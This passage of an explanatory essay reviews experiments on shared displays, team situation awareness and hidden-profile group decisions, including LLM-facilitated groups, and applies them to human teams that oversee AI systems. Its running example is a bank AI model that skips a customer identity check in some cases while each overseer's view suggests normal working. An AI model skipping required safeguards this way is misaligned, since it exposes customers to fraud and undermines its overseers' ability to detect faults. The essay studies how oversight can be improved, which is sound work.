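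*Ebola US Patient Zero*, a 2014 analysis of the case, acknowledges that electronic records have major usability problems but argues that they cannot replace basic history-taking. This is a fair criticism of the first visit, since one question from Meier about travel would probably have been enough. It does not excuse the design of the record, though. Hospital staff had already asked the question and had the answer, and patients reasonably expect not to have to repeat information to each member of staff.

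### What the hospital changed

The hospital moved the travel question to the patient's first contact with emergency staff and made the answer visible to all caregivers from the start. It added questions about contact with Ebola patients and about activities such as touching a dead animal. If any answer indicated a risk, a window popped up with instructions on what to do next. Dvorak called this a "hard stop". Previously, staff only had to document the answer and communicate it. He was not sure everyone would agree with the approach, but thought it appropriate for this hospital at the time.

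The new alert's instructions matter as much as the window they appear in. A reader who sees "Africa" in a text box has to remember the CDC's advice, while the alert shows the danger and the next step. Varga said in Healthcare Innovation's *How the Texas Health Resources Informatics Team Responded to Ebola Crisis* that asking about travel and recording the answer in free-text boxes had not been enough. The hospital also trained emergency nurses face to face at the start of every shift for several days, and later extended the screening to its other points of entry, including outpatient clinics.

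These changes would very probably have caught Duncan's case. They would help less with other rare diseases, where the decisive detail might be the patient's job or pet and might be recorded elsewhere on the nurse's form. If every such detail had its own pop-up, doctors would soon get used to dismissing them. The panel also noted that once the nurse had entered the travel history, nothing in the system would prompt anyone to review it or ask again. A short conversation between nurse and doctor before each discharge could provide that review whatever the disease, especially for a patient like Duncan, whose temperature had reached 103°F during the visit.

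## Experiments that gave teams the same display or different ones

Researchers cannot tell from an accident what would have happened if everyone had seen the same screen. At the Dallas hospital, a view that mixed nurses' notes with doctors' notes might have brought the travel history to Meier's attention or buried it under more text. Researchers can test this kind of question by giving teams the same task, with shared displays for some teams and separate ones for others. Sharing helped in some of these experiments and hurt in others, and the teams that agreed most were not always the most accurate.

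### An air-defence game for two players

*The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1999) describes an experiment for the US Air Force in which 18 pairs of paid volunteers defended an air base in a computer game. One player, the air commander, saw approaching aircraft as blank squares on a radar screen and had to decide which to shoot down. The other, the intelligence officer, saw what three sensors reported about each aircraft. The commander typed in the numbers of the aircraft that seemed most urgent. The officer weighed the sensor reports and sent back an identification, which changed the colour of the square on the commander's screen.

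Pairs earned reward points for destroying enemy aircraft and lost some for destroying friendly ones. They received penalty points when an enemy reached the base.

Each player had information the other needed. The sensors were on three radar planes, and a sensor was right 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, depending on how far its plane was from the base. Only the commander's screen showed where the planes were, so an officer with a separate display had to ask which sensor to trust.

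| Condition | What the officer saw of the commander's information | What the commander saw of the officer's information |
|---|---|---|
| Separate displays | The list of requests | The identifications |
| Full shared display | The whole screen | The whole screen |
| Abstracted shared display | The requests, the aircraft in order of distance, the reliability of each sensor and the score | The identifications, each with the sensor reports behind it |

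Six pairs played in each condition. With full sharing, the two monitors stood about six inches apart, while a barrier separated the players who had separate displays. Partners could talk to each other in every condition. Each pair played nine six-minute trials, with up to three aircraft on the screen at once in three trials, up to six in another three, and up to nine in the other three.

Pairs using the full shared display got the fewest reward points and the most penalty points. Pairs using the abstracted display got about as many reward points as pairs using separate displays and slightly fewer penalty points, but the difference in penalties could easily have been due to chance.

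With only three aircraft, the type of display made no significant difference to the score, but officers with either kind of shared display took longer over each identification, probably because they had time to look at the extra information. Differences in score appeared with six and nine aircraft. Between six and nine, rewards stopped rising for pairs with full sharing but kept rising for the others. Penalties at both levels were lowest with the abstracted display.

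Full sharing made the players coordinate more closely. With full sharing, more than half of the aircraft that officers identified were on the commander's request list, compared with fewer than a fifth in the other two conditions. These pairs followed the commander's priorities most closely but had the worst scores. Perhaps officers took longer to find out what the commander wanted next than to identify whatever was on the screen.

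Bolstad and Endsley conclude that team performance "can be greatly enhanced by the development of shared displays" that contain what members need in common. Their results support the narrower conclusion that if a busy team shares information, it should share selected items rather than whole screens. They are much weaker evidence that the team should share more than it already does.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

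Only six pairs used each type of display. Bolstad and Endsley apparently treated the 162 trials as independent observations, but each pair used the same type of display in all nine of its trials, and a skilled pair probably did well in all of them. The comparison between displays is therefore between three groups of six pairs, a smaller sample than 162 independent trials.

A rough correction suggests that this could leave the display's effects on penalties and rewards statistically insignificant. The test statistic was 5.9 for penalties and 8.7 for rewards. If trials from the same pair have a correlation of r, both numbers should be divided by about 1 + 8r, and with 18 pairs the result has to exceed about 3.7 to be significant. The statistic falls to 3.3 for penalties if r = 0.1 and for rewards if r = 0.2.

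Correlations of this size are plausible. When Bolstad and Endsley separated the individual officers in one part of the analysis, differences between officers accounted for about 72% of the variation in how long they looked at the sensor data and about 13% of the variation in their accuracy. The finding that the display mattered more at higher workloads is probably more reliable than the overall ranking, because it depends on how each pair's score changed between workload levels.

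The conditions also differed in ways other than the display. Pairs with separate displays were told nothing about each other's jobs, so they had to talk to find out what their partner did and needed. Members of most real teams know more about each other's work, and separate displays might work better for them. The written instructions for officers with the abstracted display explained how the team scored points and gave the exact reliability figures. The other officers' instructions included neither, so some of the benefit of the abstracted display may have come from the better instructions.

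### An earlier study in which sharing helped later

The same researchers had already used a simpler version of the game. In *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, Bolstad and Endsley (1998) tested 16 pairs. Each pair played five ten-minute trials with full sharing and five with separate displays, and half of the pairs started with sharing. The researchers also let the partners in half of the pairs read each other's job descriptions and plan together beforehand.

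Knowing the partner's job helped pairs avoid penalties. Pairs who knew it averaged 150 penalty points per trial, while the others averaged 218. Rewards did not differ significantly.

The effect of the displays depended on their order. Officers identified aircraft more slowly while they could see the commander's screen, but they were fastest of all after the researchers removed it. Pairs who began with separate displays received about 244 penalty points per trial in that phase, compared with fewer than 175 in every other phase. Bolstad and Endsley suggest that watching a partner's screen taught the players what the partner needed, and that afterwards the screen was mostly a distraction. The players who began with neither a shared display nor a description of the partner's job never became very good, even after they got the shared display.

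The 1999 report says that teams in this earlier study "performed worse with a shared display", and that the new results confirm this. That is true of the officers' speed but not of the penalties. Among pairs in their first five trials, those with full sharing received fewer penalty points than those without it. The two studies therefore conflict on whether full sharing costs a team points. The later game was harder, with up to nine aircraft where the earlier one had six, and nobody took the shared display away halfway through. Either difference might explain the conflict. (The 1998 analysis does not properly account for differences between pairs either.)

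If the explanation about learning is right, full sharing could be useful for training. A new member of an oversight team could spend a few days watching a colleague's screen and then return to a role-filtered view with a better idea of what to pass on.

The highest-scoring pairs in the 1998 study coordinated very little. In five of the six best pairs, the officer identified every aircraft as soon as it appeared and mostly ignored the commander's requests. Where the players knew each other's jobs, the commander asked only about urgent cases, such as aircraft about to collide. This division of labour exhausted the officer and bored the commander, and Bolstad and Endsley expect it to break down with more aircraft. But the pairs' scores show that two people can do well with different information if one reliably supplies what the other needs.

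### Sensors that disagreed or stayed silent

The three sensors agreed on a third of the aircraft. For another third, at least one sensor gave no report, and for the rest, at least one contradicted another. Officers' accuracy fell sharply when two sensors reported an F-16 and the third sensor reported something else. When the third sensor gave no report, officers answered as though it would have agreed, and their accuracy barely fell.

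A blank sensor might just as easily have disagreed. Bolstad and Endsley mention a separate experiment in which experienced military pilots made the same assumption. The power operators in Ohio made much the same mistake with missing alarms.

In the 1999 study, when the single dissenting sensor was the most reliable one, officers followed it 49% of the time and the two weaker sensors 47.5% of the time. Across all the conflicts, officers with separate displays relied more on the most reliable sensor, while those with either kind of shared display relied more on the majority. This is odd because the abstracted display showed each sensor's reliability, while officers with separate displays had to ask for it. Perhaps people pay more attention to a figure they have asked for than to one that is always in the corner of the screen.

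### Views of traffic, a plant and a control room

*A comparison of shared and distributed situation awareness in teams* (Kitchin and Baber, 2016) gave all team members the same job, identifying a "rogue" vehicle in road traffic, whereas the players in the air-defence game had different jobs. In one version everyone saw the same information in the same format, and in the other each person had a different view of the traffic. Teams with different views were less accurate, and communication between members did not change this.

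Talking may have failed to help because a pattern of movement is hard to describe to someone who cannot see it. An event such as "the new version went live at noon" is easy to report, but an impression such as "that car is driving strangely" is harder to combine with what a colleague has seen from another angle. Groups also tend to discuss information their members already share. When Kitchin and Baber simulated such teams on a computer, the members' expertise affected how well they did the task and how they communicated, so expert teams might cope with different views in ways that novices cannot.

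Three years later, Kitchin (2019), in *Modelling the dynamics of team situation awareness*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Teams in her doctoral research performed better and more accurately when they did not share information than when they concentrated on sharing it, and not everyone needed the same information when the team made key decisions. The two findings are compatible if "sharing" in the first means what people can see and in the second means how much effort they put into telling each other. For example, a team might benefit from a common view of the road and still waste time on constant updates.

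Shared displays also helped pairs who ran a simulated process plant, especially when unexpected faults arose. Partners who could see the same displays needed to question each other less about the state of the plant before agreeing on what to do. In the air-defence game, by contrast, full sharing did the most harm when the players were busiest. A partner's screen is probably more relevant during a plant fault, when both operators have the same problem to diagnose, than when more aircraft appear and each specialist has more separate work.

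In *Team Performance in a Simulated Maritime Control Room*, Michailovs, Pond and colleagues (2019) studied the largest teams in this group of experiments, with six members each. Sixteen teams of novices worked out the position, course and speed of vessels detected at sea. Eight teams used integrated consoles, which passed information freely to one another. In the other eight, the operators had to say some of it aloud. Teams with integrated consoles had a lower workload and better situation awareness, reached solutions faster, and produced a more accurate picture of the vessels. The arrangement of the consoles in the room made no difference.

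This is good evidence against making people read out data that a computer could pass on. It is weaker evidence for sharing itself, because the integrated screens were based on task analyses and workshops with users, and better design may explain some of the advantage. The teams also did not see everything on each other's screens, so the result is more consistent with the relative success of the abstracted display than with a case for full sharing.

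### Showing who has taken a task

A very small amount of shared information can make a difference. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey studied teams of three in which each person controlled simulated robot vehicles. The vehicles had to identify unknown contacts on a map and then either deliver aid or deal with a threat. Players could not see one another's screens, but they could send chat messages and press a button to see where the others' vehicles were.

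In a first experiment, ten teams wasted a lot of effort when every member could do every kind of task. In one case, a player sent vehicles to four contacts that teammates had already taken, and all of that player's vehicles ended up idle while nobody worked on another contact.

A second experiment with 24 teams therefore added two cues. When someone sent a vehicle to a contact, the contact's icon turned white and shrank on everyone's map. A separate list showed the contacts nobody had taken. Each team played with neither cue, each cue alone, and both together, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the results.

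| | Neither cue | Both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a contact | 292 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Chat messages per session | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Time spent looking at other players' vehicles | 261 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 49.8 | 45.9 |

The white icons also reduced the number of times two people went after the same contact. The list alone did little to reduce this duplication, though it saved more time than the icons alone. Players found the icons easier to read but complained that the colour change hid the contact's type. The list blocked part of the map, and teams hid the list for a fifth of the session on average.

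The cues showed each player only whether somebody had already taken a contact. Because everyone knew how the cues worked, players could also assume that their teammates had the same information, which gave them some common ground without having to send messages. The radar crew over Iraq had no such cue showing whether anyone was dealing with the unknown contact. Gao and colleagues also cite a study of simulated forest-fire fighting in which a team display helped most when communication broke down.

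### Agreement and accuracy in Scud Hunt

Perla, Markowitz and colleagues (2000), in *Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness*, designed a game to measure how closely team members' understanding of a situation matches. In Scud Hunt, four players search a grid of 25 squares for three hidden missile launchers. Each player controls different sensors, such as a satellite, a drone or a spy, and only that player sees what those sensors report. Sensors can miss a launcher or report one that isn't there. After each turn, every player privately names the squares most likely to contain a launcher.

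The team's score is the total number of squares named, counting repeats, divided by the number of different squares. If four players name three squares each and their choices cover eight different squares, the score is 12/8 = 1.5. For four players, the score ranges from 1 (no overlap) to 4 (complete agreement).

Six teams each played six games. They could talk by telephone in some games, use text chat in others, and not communicate at all in the rest. In half of the games they saw a shared map of all the search results. The averages below come from Perla and colleagues' scores for the 36 games.

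| | No shared map | Shared map |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 1.36 | 2.43 |
| Text chat | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Telephone | 2.40 | 2.59 |

Either communication or a shared map alone raised agreement from 1.36 to about 2.4, and having both added only a little. Text and voice worked about equally well, but the players had unlimited time, and typing might be more of a disadvantage when time is short.

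Communication worked much better here than in the traffic task. One reason may be that a finding like "the satellite found something in B3" is easy to put into words. But Kitchin and Baber measured whether teams were right, while Perla and colleagues measured only whether the players agreed.

The shared map did not show which sensor had produced each result, so players who could not communicate had to guess how much to trust it. The team that faced this condition in its first game scored only 1.42. Three teams that had already played at least two games scored between 2.8 and 3.2. Perla and colleagues noticed that teams with a fixed routine for placing their sensors did better in this condition, because members could work out from experience whose result they were looking at. Overall scores also varied by team. One team averaged 1.5 over its six games, while the others averaged between 2.3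 and 2.7, and Perla and colleagues allowed for these differences in their analysis.

Four players who all name the same three empty squares get a perfect score of 4. Perla and colleagues recognised this problem and wondered whether one strong personality might lead a team to agree on the wrong squares, but they did not have time to compare agreement with accuracy.

In a later study for the US Army, *Performance in Non-Face-to-Face Collaborative Information Environments* (Schaab, Dressel and colleagues, 2007), 28 pairs of students played a game from separate rooms. Half of the pairs learned about their own sensors and their partner's. The other half went through the training on their own sensors twice. In the second game, the pairs who knew about each other's sensors found significantly more launchers, but partners who knew only their own sensors agreed with each other significantly more.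 As in the earlier study, whether players talked or typed made no significant difference.

So the pairs with more agreement were less accurate. Perhaps a player who doesn't know how often a partner's satellite is wrong tends to accept what the partner says, while one who does know may doubt it and choose a different square. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it does show that an oversight team should be careful about using agreement to measure how well it understands a system. If three people give the same account of an AI system's behaviour, they may have checked one another's evidence or adopted the same unchecked claim.

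### The same picture or compatible ones

These experiments bear on a long dispute about how much awareness team members need to share. Endsley holds that whenever two people both need a fact, they should understand it the same way. The main alternative, distributed situation awareness, treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and tools. Stanton et al., in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, argue that sharing awareness is not always desirable because the people and devices in a system have different purposes. *Is it really better to share* focuses on whether members of a team hold the same picture or "different, but compatible, views on the situation". Stewart, Stanton and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, applied the theory to the crew of a radar aircraft of the same family as the one over Iraq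 in 1994.

The best argument for the distributed view is that team members specialise. A team divides its work because no one person can follow all of it, and members who tried to maintain the same picture would lose the benefit of dividing it. A safety reviewer and an engineer who read the same log will understand it differently, and the team would be worse off if they didn't. The team needs the right information to reach the right person or device at the right time. The best pairs in the 1998 air-defence game worked roughly like this, as did the teams in Kitchin's doctoral research.

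Endsley convincingly replies that shared situation awareness was only ever meant to cover what team members need in common. The abstracted display applied this idea by keeping most of each screen private, and it worked better than full sharing. Much of the argument for distributed situation awareness is therefore directed against a position she does not hold.

Her best argument is about information that more than one person needs. People act on what they believe, so when two of them hold different beliefs about something both need to know, at least one is likely to act wrongly. Over Iraq, the en route controller knew that two friendly helicopters were in the zone, but the fighter pilots believed that no friendly aircraft were there. "The system" contained the information, but that did not help the pilots. The traffic experiment supports her on this point, because people with different views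 of the same scene did worse and could not make up for it by talking.

Supporters of the distributed view can reply that they would not call those beliefs compatible. They would look for where information should have passed between parts of the system, such as the missing handover between the two controllers. This is useful in practice because it directs attention to the connections between people as well as to what each person knew. The distributed view can also include a display or software that stores information nobody remembers, which Endsley and Jones's definition leaves out.

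The weak point of the distributed view is the word "compatible". If researchers call two views compatible whenever the work goes well and incompatible after an accident, the theory can only explain outcomes after the fact. Researchers need to say in advance which differences are harmless. The engineer's average and the reviewer's individual conversations could be a sensible division of labour or the reason that both miss a fault, and calling them compatible does not show which.

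Endsley's approach is more definite, since designers can list what each role needs and share whatever appears on more than one list. But it depends just as much on foresight. An analysis of the F-15 squadron's normal tasks might well have left out the helicopter schedule.

The two sides disagree less about display design than the dispute suggests. Neither gives a reason to show identical screens to people with different jobs, and both would want the fighter pilots to know about the helicopters. The experiments support this common position. Full sharing slowed busy specialists, while selected information about a colleague's work usually helped or did no harm. The evidence is thin, because most of the players were students or other novices and the teams were small. The researchers also designed the abstracted displays knowing which facts the players would need from each other, whereas an oversight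 team usually has to choose what to share before it knows what will go wrong.

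## Experiments on groups whose members each hold part of the evidence

In the display experiments, researchers decided what people could see on their screens. Another line of research, which goes back to the 1980s, uses written sheets instead. Each member of a small group reads a sheet with part of the evidence, then the group talks and makes a decision. Because the researchers wrote the sheets, they know which facts the group had between them and can count how many came up in the discussion.

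Most of these experiments use a hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a small example. Three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person counts two facts against the suspect and one in favour, so all three would vote guilty. But together they have three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

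### A student election with the facts split up

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read all 16 attributes of each candidate. In others, each member read only ten per candidate, which the researchers had chosen to make B look better than A.

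| Facts about the candidates | The whole group had | Each member had |
|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 8 | 2 |
| A, negative | 4 | 4 |
| B, positive | 4 | 4 |
| B, negative | 4 | 1 |
| C, positive | 4 | 1 |
| C, negative | 4 | 1 |

No two members had the same positive facts about A. If each had mentioned both of theirs, the group would have had all eight.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with split facts, only 18% did. (These 38 include a second version of the task, in which half the members' sheets favoured B and the other half's favoured C. Those groups did no better.)

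Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. In the version shown in the table, 25% of members preferred A before the discussion and 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, although most had read those points beforehand. All seven groups with split facts that chose A included at least two people who had favoured A from the start, so it is doubtful that any group discovered A's merits by pooling what its members knew.

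Stasser and Titus warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked. They also collected the sheets before the discussion, so people had to argue from memory.

Later experiments have confirmed the basic result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies from 25 years. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups with split facts were between four and five times less likely to do so.

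Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, also report from the same analysis that the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how many of the private facts came up, but at only 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on them. Mentioning a private fact therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found something similar when groups of three had to work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts everyone had, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected how well they chose.

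### The chance that a fact comes up

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Stasser and Titus reasoned that the more people know a fact, the more likely it is that at least one of them will remember and mention it. Suppose that each person who holds a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n holders stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the fact comes up with probability

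1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a team of three with p = 0.3, a fact that all three hold comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, while a private fact comes up with probability 0.30. The relative gap widens if the team needs two facts to see the problem. Both come up with probability 0.43 if everyone holds them, but only 0.09 if each is private. The bank's faulty identity check left three traces, one in each person's view. On the same assumptions, all three traces would come up in about 3% of discussions, compared with 28% if everyone had seen all of them.

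The formula also suggests that a little overlap between views makes a private fact much more likely to come up. If one more colleague sees the fact, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.51. Adding people who don't see it leaves the probability at 0.30, even in a team of five, where a fact that everyone holds comes up with probability 0.83. This fits a pattern in the published experiments, where larger groups discussed a greater proportion of the facts everyone had, but not necessarily more of the private ones.

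The calculation assumes that people stay silent independently of one another, and that each fact comes up independently of the others. Neither assumption is quite true. People often add what they know once a colleague has raised a subject, which would help private facts come up. And if one quiet person holds both of the facts that the team needs, those facts will tend to come up together or not at all, so the chance of getting both would be somewhere between 0.09 and 0.30. The formula also gives every fact the same p, but people are probably more willing to mention facts that support their own opinion.

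### Early preferences and facts that nobody else can confirm

A group can still get the answer wrong after its members exchange every fact. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals working alone a misleading set of facts about job candidates, then the written record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Most people still missed the best candidate because they judged the new facts by the preference they had already formed. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything.

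Group members can also share preferences instead of facts. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, recorded one group whose members mentioned no facts. They named their favourite candidate, found that they agreed, and chose that candidate. Nicholson and colleagues describe another experiment in which people received made-up information about the other members' preferences. Of these people, 28% found the right answer, compared with 61% of those who knew nothing about the others' preferences.

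Group members also respond less enthusiastically to private facts when someone does mention them. The National Communication Association explains that listeners cannot confirm a fact they are hearing for the first time and may not entirely trust it. After a lukewarm response, the speaker may not bring the fact up again. People who mention facts that everyone knows come across as more competent and have more influence on the group.

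Role-filtered views would probably make this worse, since colleagues can't confirm a person's report from their own screens. If the support manager at the bank says two customers don't remember changing their accounts, the engineer has only the manager's word for it. A link to the two complaints would let the engineer check.

The failures do not seem to come from a lack of motivation. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which the members all had the same goals and had money at stake. The groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

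### Disagreement

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied 135 groups of three students who each chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers first asked each student for a preference, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members did not.

| How the group began | Groups that chose the best pilot |
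|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Facts split, everyone preferred the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Facts split, members disagreed and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Facts split, members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

A group does better when one member is right from the start, but disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. Their success did not depend on whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

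The groups were not fully random, because the researchers could only use people who held particular opinions. Someone who preferred the best pilot despite misleading evidence may also have been a better judge. But this cannot easily explain the difference between 7% and 26%, since nobody in those groups had picked the best pilot.

In 1985, Stasser and Titus hoped for the same effect in the groups whose members received sheets favouring different candidates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this worked imperfectly, because members with different sheets do not necessarily form different opinions.

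This is an argument for giving the members of an oversight team different views. People who see different evidence are more likely to reach different conclusions, and disagreement gives them a reason to compare their evidence. But the bank's employees would not benefit, because each of their views suggests that the assistant is working normally. They would begin in agreement on the wrong answer, like the groups that succeeded 7% of the time.

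A team can also assign someone to disagree, with mixed results. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had each member argue for a different option. These groups exchanged more facts than groups that talked freely but, according to Nicholson and colleagues, did not make better decisions. Nicholson and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which groups with a devil's advocate, assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions but had more personal friction.

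### Structure, directories and good questions

In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, 40% of groups found the right answer when they had to exchange facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. Exchanging facts first is one of the easiest remedies, because the chair of a meeting only has to ask "What have you seen?" before "Do you think there is a problem?"

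*Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that individuals were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option if they listed and organised everything that had come up in a discussion. Sorting the facts further, by whether they were new or whether they were good or bad, didn't add to the benefit. Nicholson and colleagues had groups in a hiring task imagine that their decision had failed badly and then work out why. This exercise improved both the exchange of facts and the decisions.

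The review by Nicholson and colleagues lists few measures that have improved both sharing and decisions. Two are making a group rank all its options and telling members who knows what. For example, an engineer who knows that only the support manager sees complaints can ask about them, and can also tell that nobody else will mention them. The benefit of knowing who knows what fits the later Scud Hunt study, in which partners who had learned about each other's sensors found more launchers.

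A good leader may achieve much the same by asking questions. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people lead several teams through problems such as finding the cause of a fault in a machine. Each leader had three followers who held clues the leader lacked. Leaders one standard deviation above the average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below it solved 10%. Better leaders asked more questions but did not use more words, and their teams took turns more often. These are correlations, so they don't prove that an average leader would improve by asking more questions.

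### A language model that asked everyone to speak

All of these remedies need someone to apply them, and most teams have no trained facilitator. Two experiments have tested whether a language model can act as the facilitator.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, which first appeared in August 2025, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three invented cities to host an international sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and counting each good point as plus one and each bad point as minus one gave the best city a score of 6 and the runner-up 2. But each member's sheet listed only some of the facts, and on every sheet the runner-up scored highest.

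About a quarter of the groups had no help. Another quarter saw a single message at the start saying that people might have different information and should share it. In the third set, a sixth participant acted as facilitator. The last set had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human facilitator and the model had the same instructions, which were to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any of the facts about the cities.

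The model did get people to share more. Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the model's groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. This was probably because the model called on people directly, which it did in 68% of its messages. The human facilitators, who were ordinary participants without training, did so in 25% of theirs.

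The decisions did not improve. The best city won in 31% of groups without help, 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with the model. These differences could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the model's true effect, compared with no help, between a drop of 23 percentage points and a gain of 6, so a large benefit is unlikely.

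Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen if it had added up the good and bad points its members mentioned. The best city would have won in 63% of groups with the model's help and 60% of groups without any help, so the extra facts rarely changed which city came out ahead. In both cases, many groups had enough evidence in the chat to identify the best city but chose another. Their choices depended more on what they had heard about the runner-up, which everyone had initially favoured, than on what they had heard about the best city.

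The model also made some participants uncomfortable, and one said that being called on "made me feel a bit pressured". Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators, and participants found it more distracting. They still rated it better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information.

### A language model that chose when to step in

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. In their study, 138 groups of three used a text chat to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone in the group saw the same four, and each member also saw two that nobody else had. The best candidate had four ratings of "exceptional" and the others had three each. Before the discussion, one member saw ratings that favoured the best candidate,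 and the other two members each saw ratings that favoured a different rival.

A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, read the chat as it went along. After new messages it gave each of three possible steps a score from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be:

- summarise what people had said;
- encourage a quiet member to contribute;
- argue against an option on which the group was agreeing too quickly.

If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a suitable message. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator whose messages only that member could see. The model saw the candidates' ratings only where members mentioned them.

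Of the 46 groups without help, 15 (33%) voted unanimously for the best candidate. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 (57%) did. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings of the best candidate, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which is not a significant improvement, but they repeated facts that everyone already had about half as often.

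The shared facilitator's instructions included a directory of which member held which kinds of rating, so it could direct questions about teaching or funding to the right member. This may have contributed to the result. An organisation knows which role sees which data, so it could give a facilitator similar instructions.

Some of the improvement may reflect greater agreement rather than greater accuracy. A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. The odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with a facilitator as without one.

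Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough, on their own sheet or in the chat, to put the best candidate clearly first. Among groups where at most one member had seen enough, 25 of 56 with a facilitator still voted unanimously for that candidate, compared with 6 of 28 without one. People in those groups may have trusted a well-informed colleague or been lucky. But facilitated groups also did better where two or three members had seen enough, with 27 of 36 succeeding, compared with 9 of 18 without a facilitator. The facilitators therefore probably helped people use the facts they had, though the subgroups are small.

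The two experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure why only one model improved decisions.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' first impressions | All favoured the same wrong city | Each favoured a different candidate, one of them the best |
| Rule for the right answer | Members had to weigh the facts themselves | Most "exceptional" ratings |
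| Facilitator | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds | GPT-5, when it judged that a message would help |
| Right choice without a facilitator | 31% | 33% |
| Right choice with a language model | 23% | 57% |

The members' first impressions explain the difference at least as well as the newer model and its better timing, though those may well have mattered too. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups did much better when members disagreed at the start and one of them was right. Córdova and colleagues' participants also knew exactly how to score the candidates, so a good summary nearly gave them the answer. In the other experiment, people could hear every fact and still decide that the ones about their favourite city mattered most. An oversight team that agrees that all is well, and has no rule for what counts as a fault, is more like the groups that the model did not help.

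Participants preferred the shared facilitator to the private ones. One person with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". Private messages also do not build common ground, because nobody knows what the others have been told.

### Where an oversight team differs from these groups

Participants in these experiments could learn a private fact only if its holder mentioned it. Members of a real team can search a log, open a colleague's page or come back to the question the next day. This should make them more successful, but it may not change what they talk about. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* (Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons), senior executives looked up their own information about job candidates instead of receiving prepared sheets. Facts that all of them had found still came up more often than facts that only one of them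 had found.

Colleagues also know one another, which seems to help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when the important clues were split among members. This was because groups with acquaintances pooled their information, whereas strangers tended to add up their opinions.

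Researchers design a hidden profile so that the facts everyone has point to the wrong answer. This is presumably unusual in everyday work, so the experiments exaggerate how often a team will go wrong by relying on the facts they share. They are a better guide to the faults that concern an oversight team most, because someone would probably have already investigated a fault that the shared facts pointed to.

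In another respect, the experiments make the task easier than it is at the bank. Participants knew they had to make a decision and had a short list of options. Stasser and Titus told participants that others might have different facts, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also told theirs that one option was clearly the best. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may be less likely to overlook private facts if they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. Nobody at the bank has been told that there is a problem to solve, and nobody has a list of options that includes "the assistant skips the identity check when customers mix languages".

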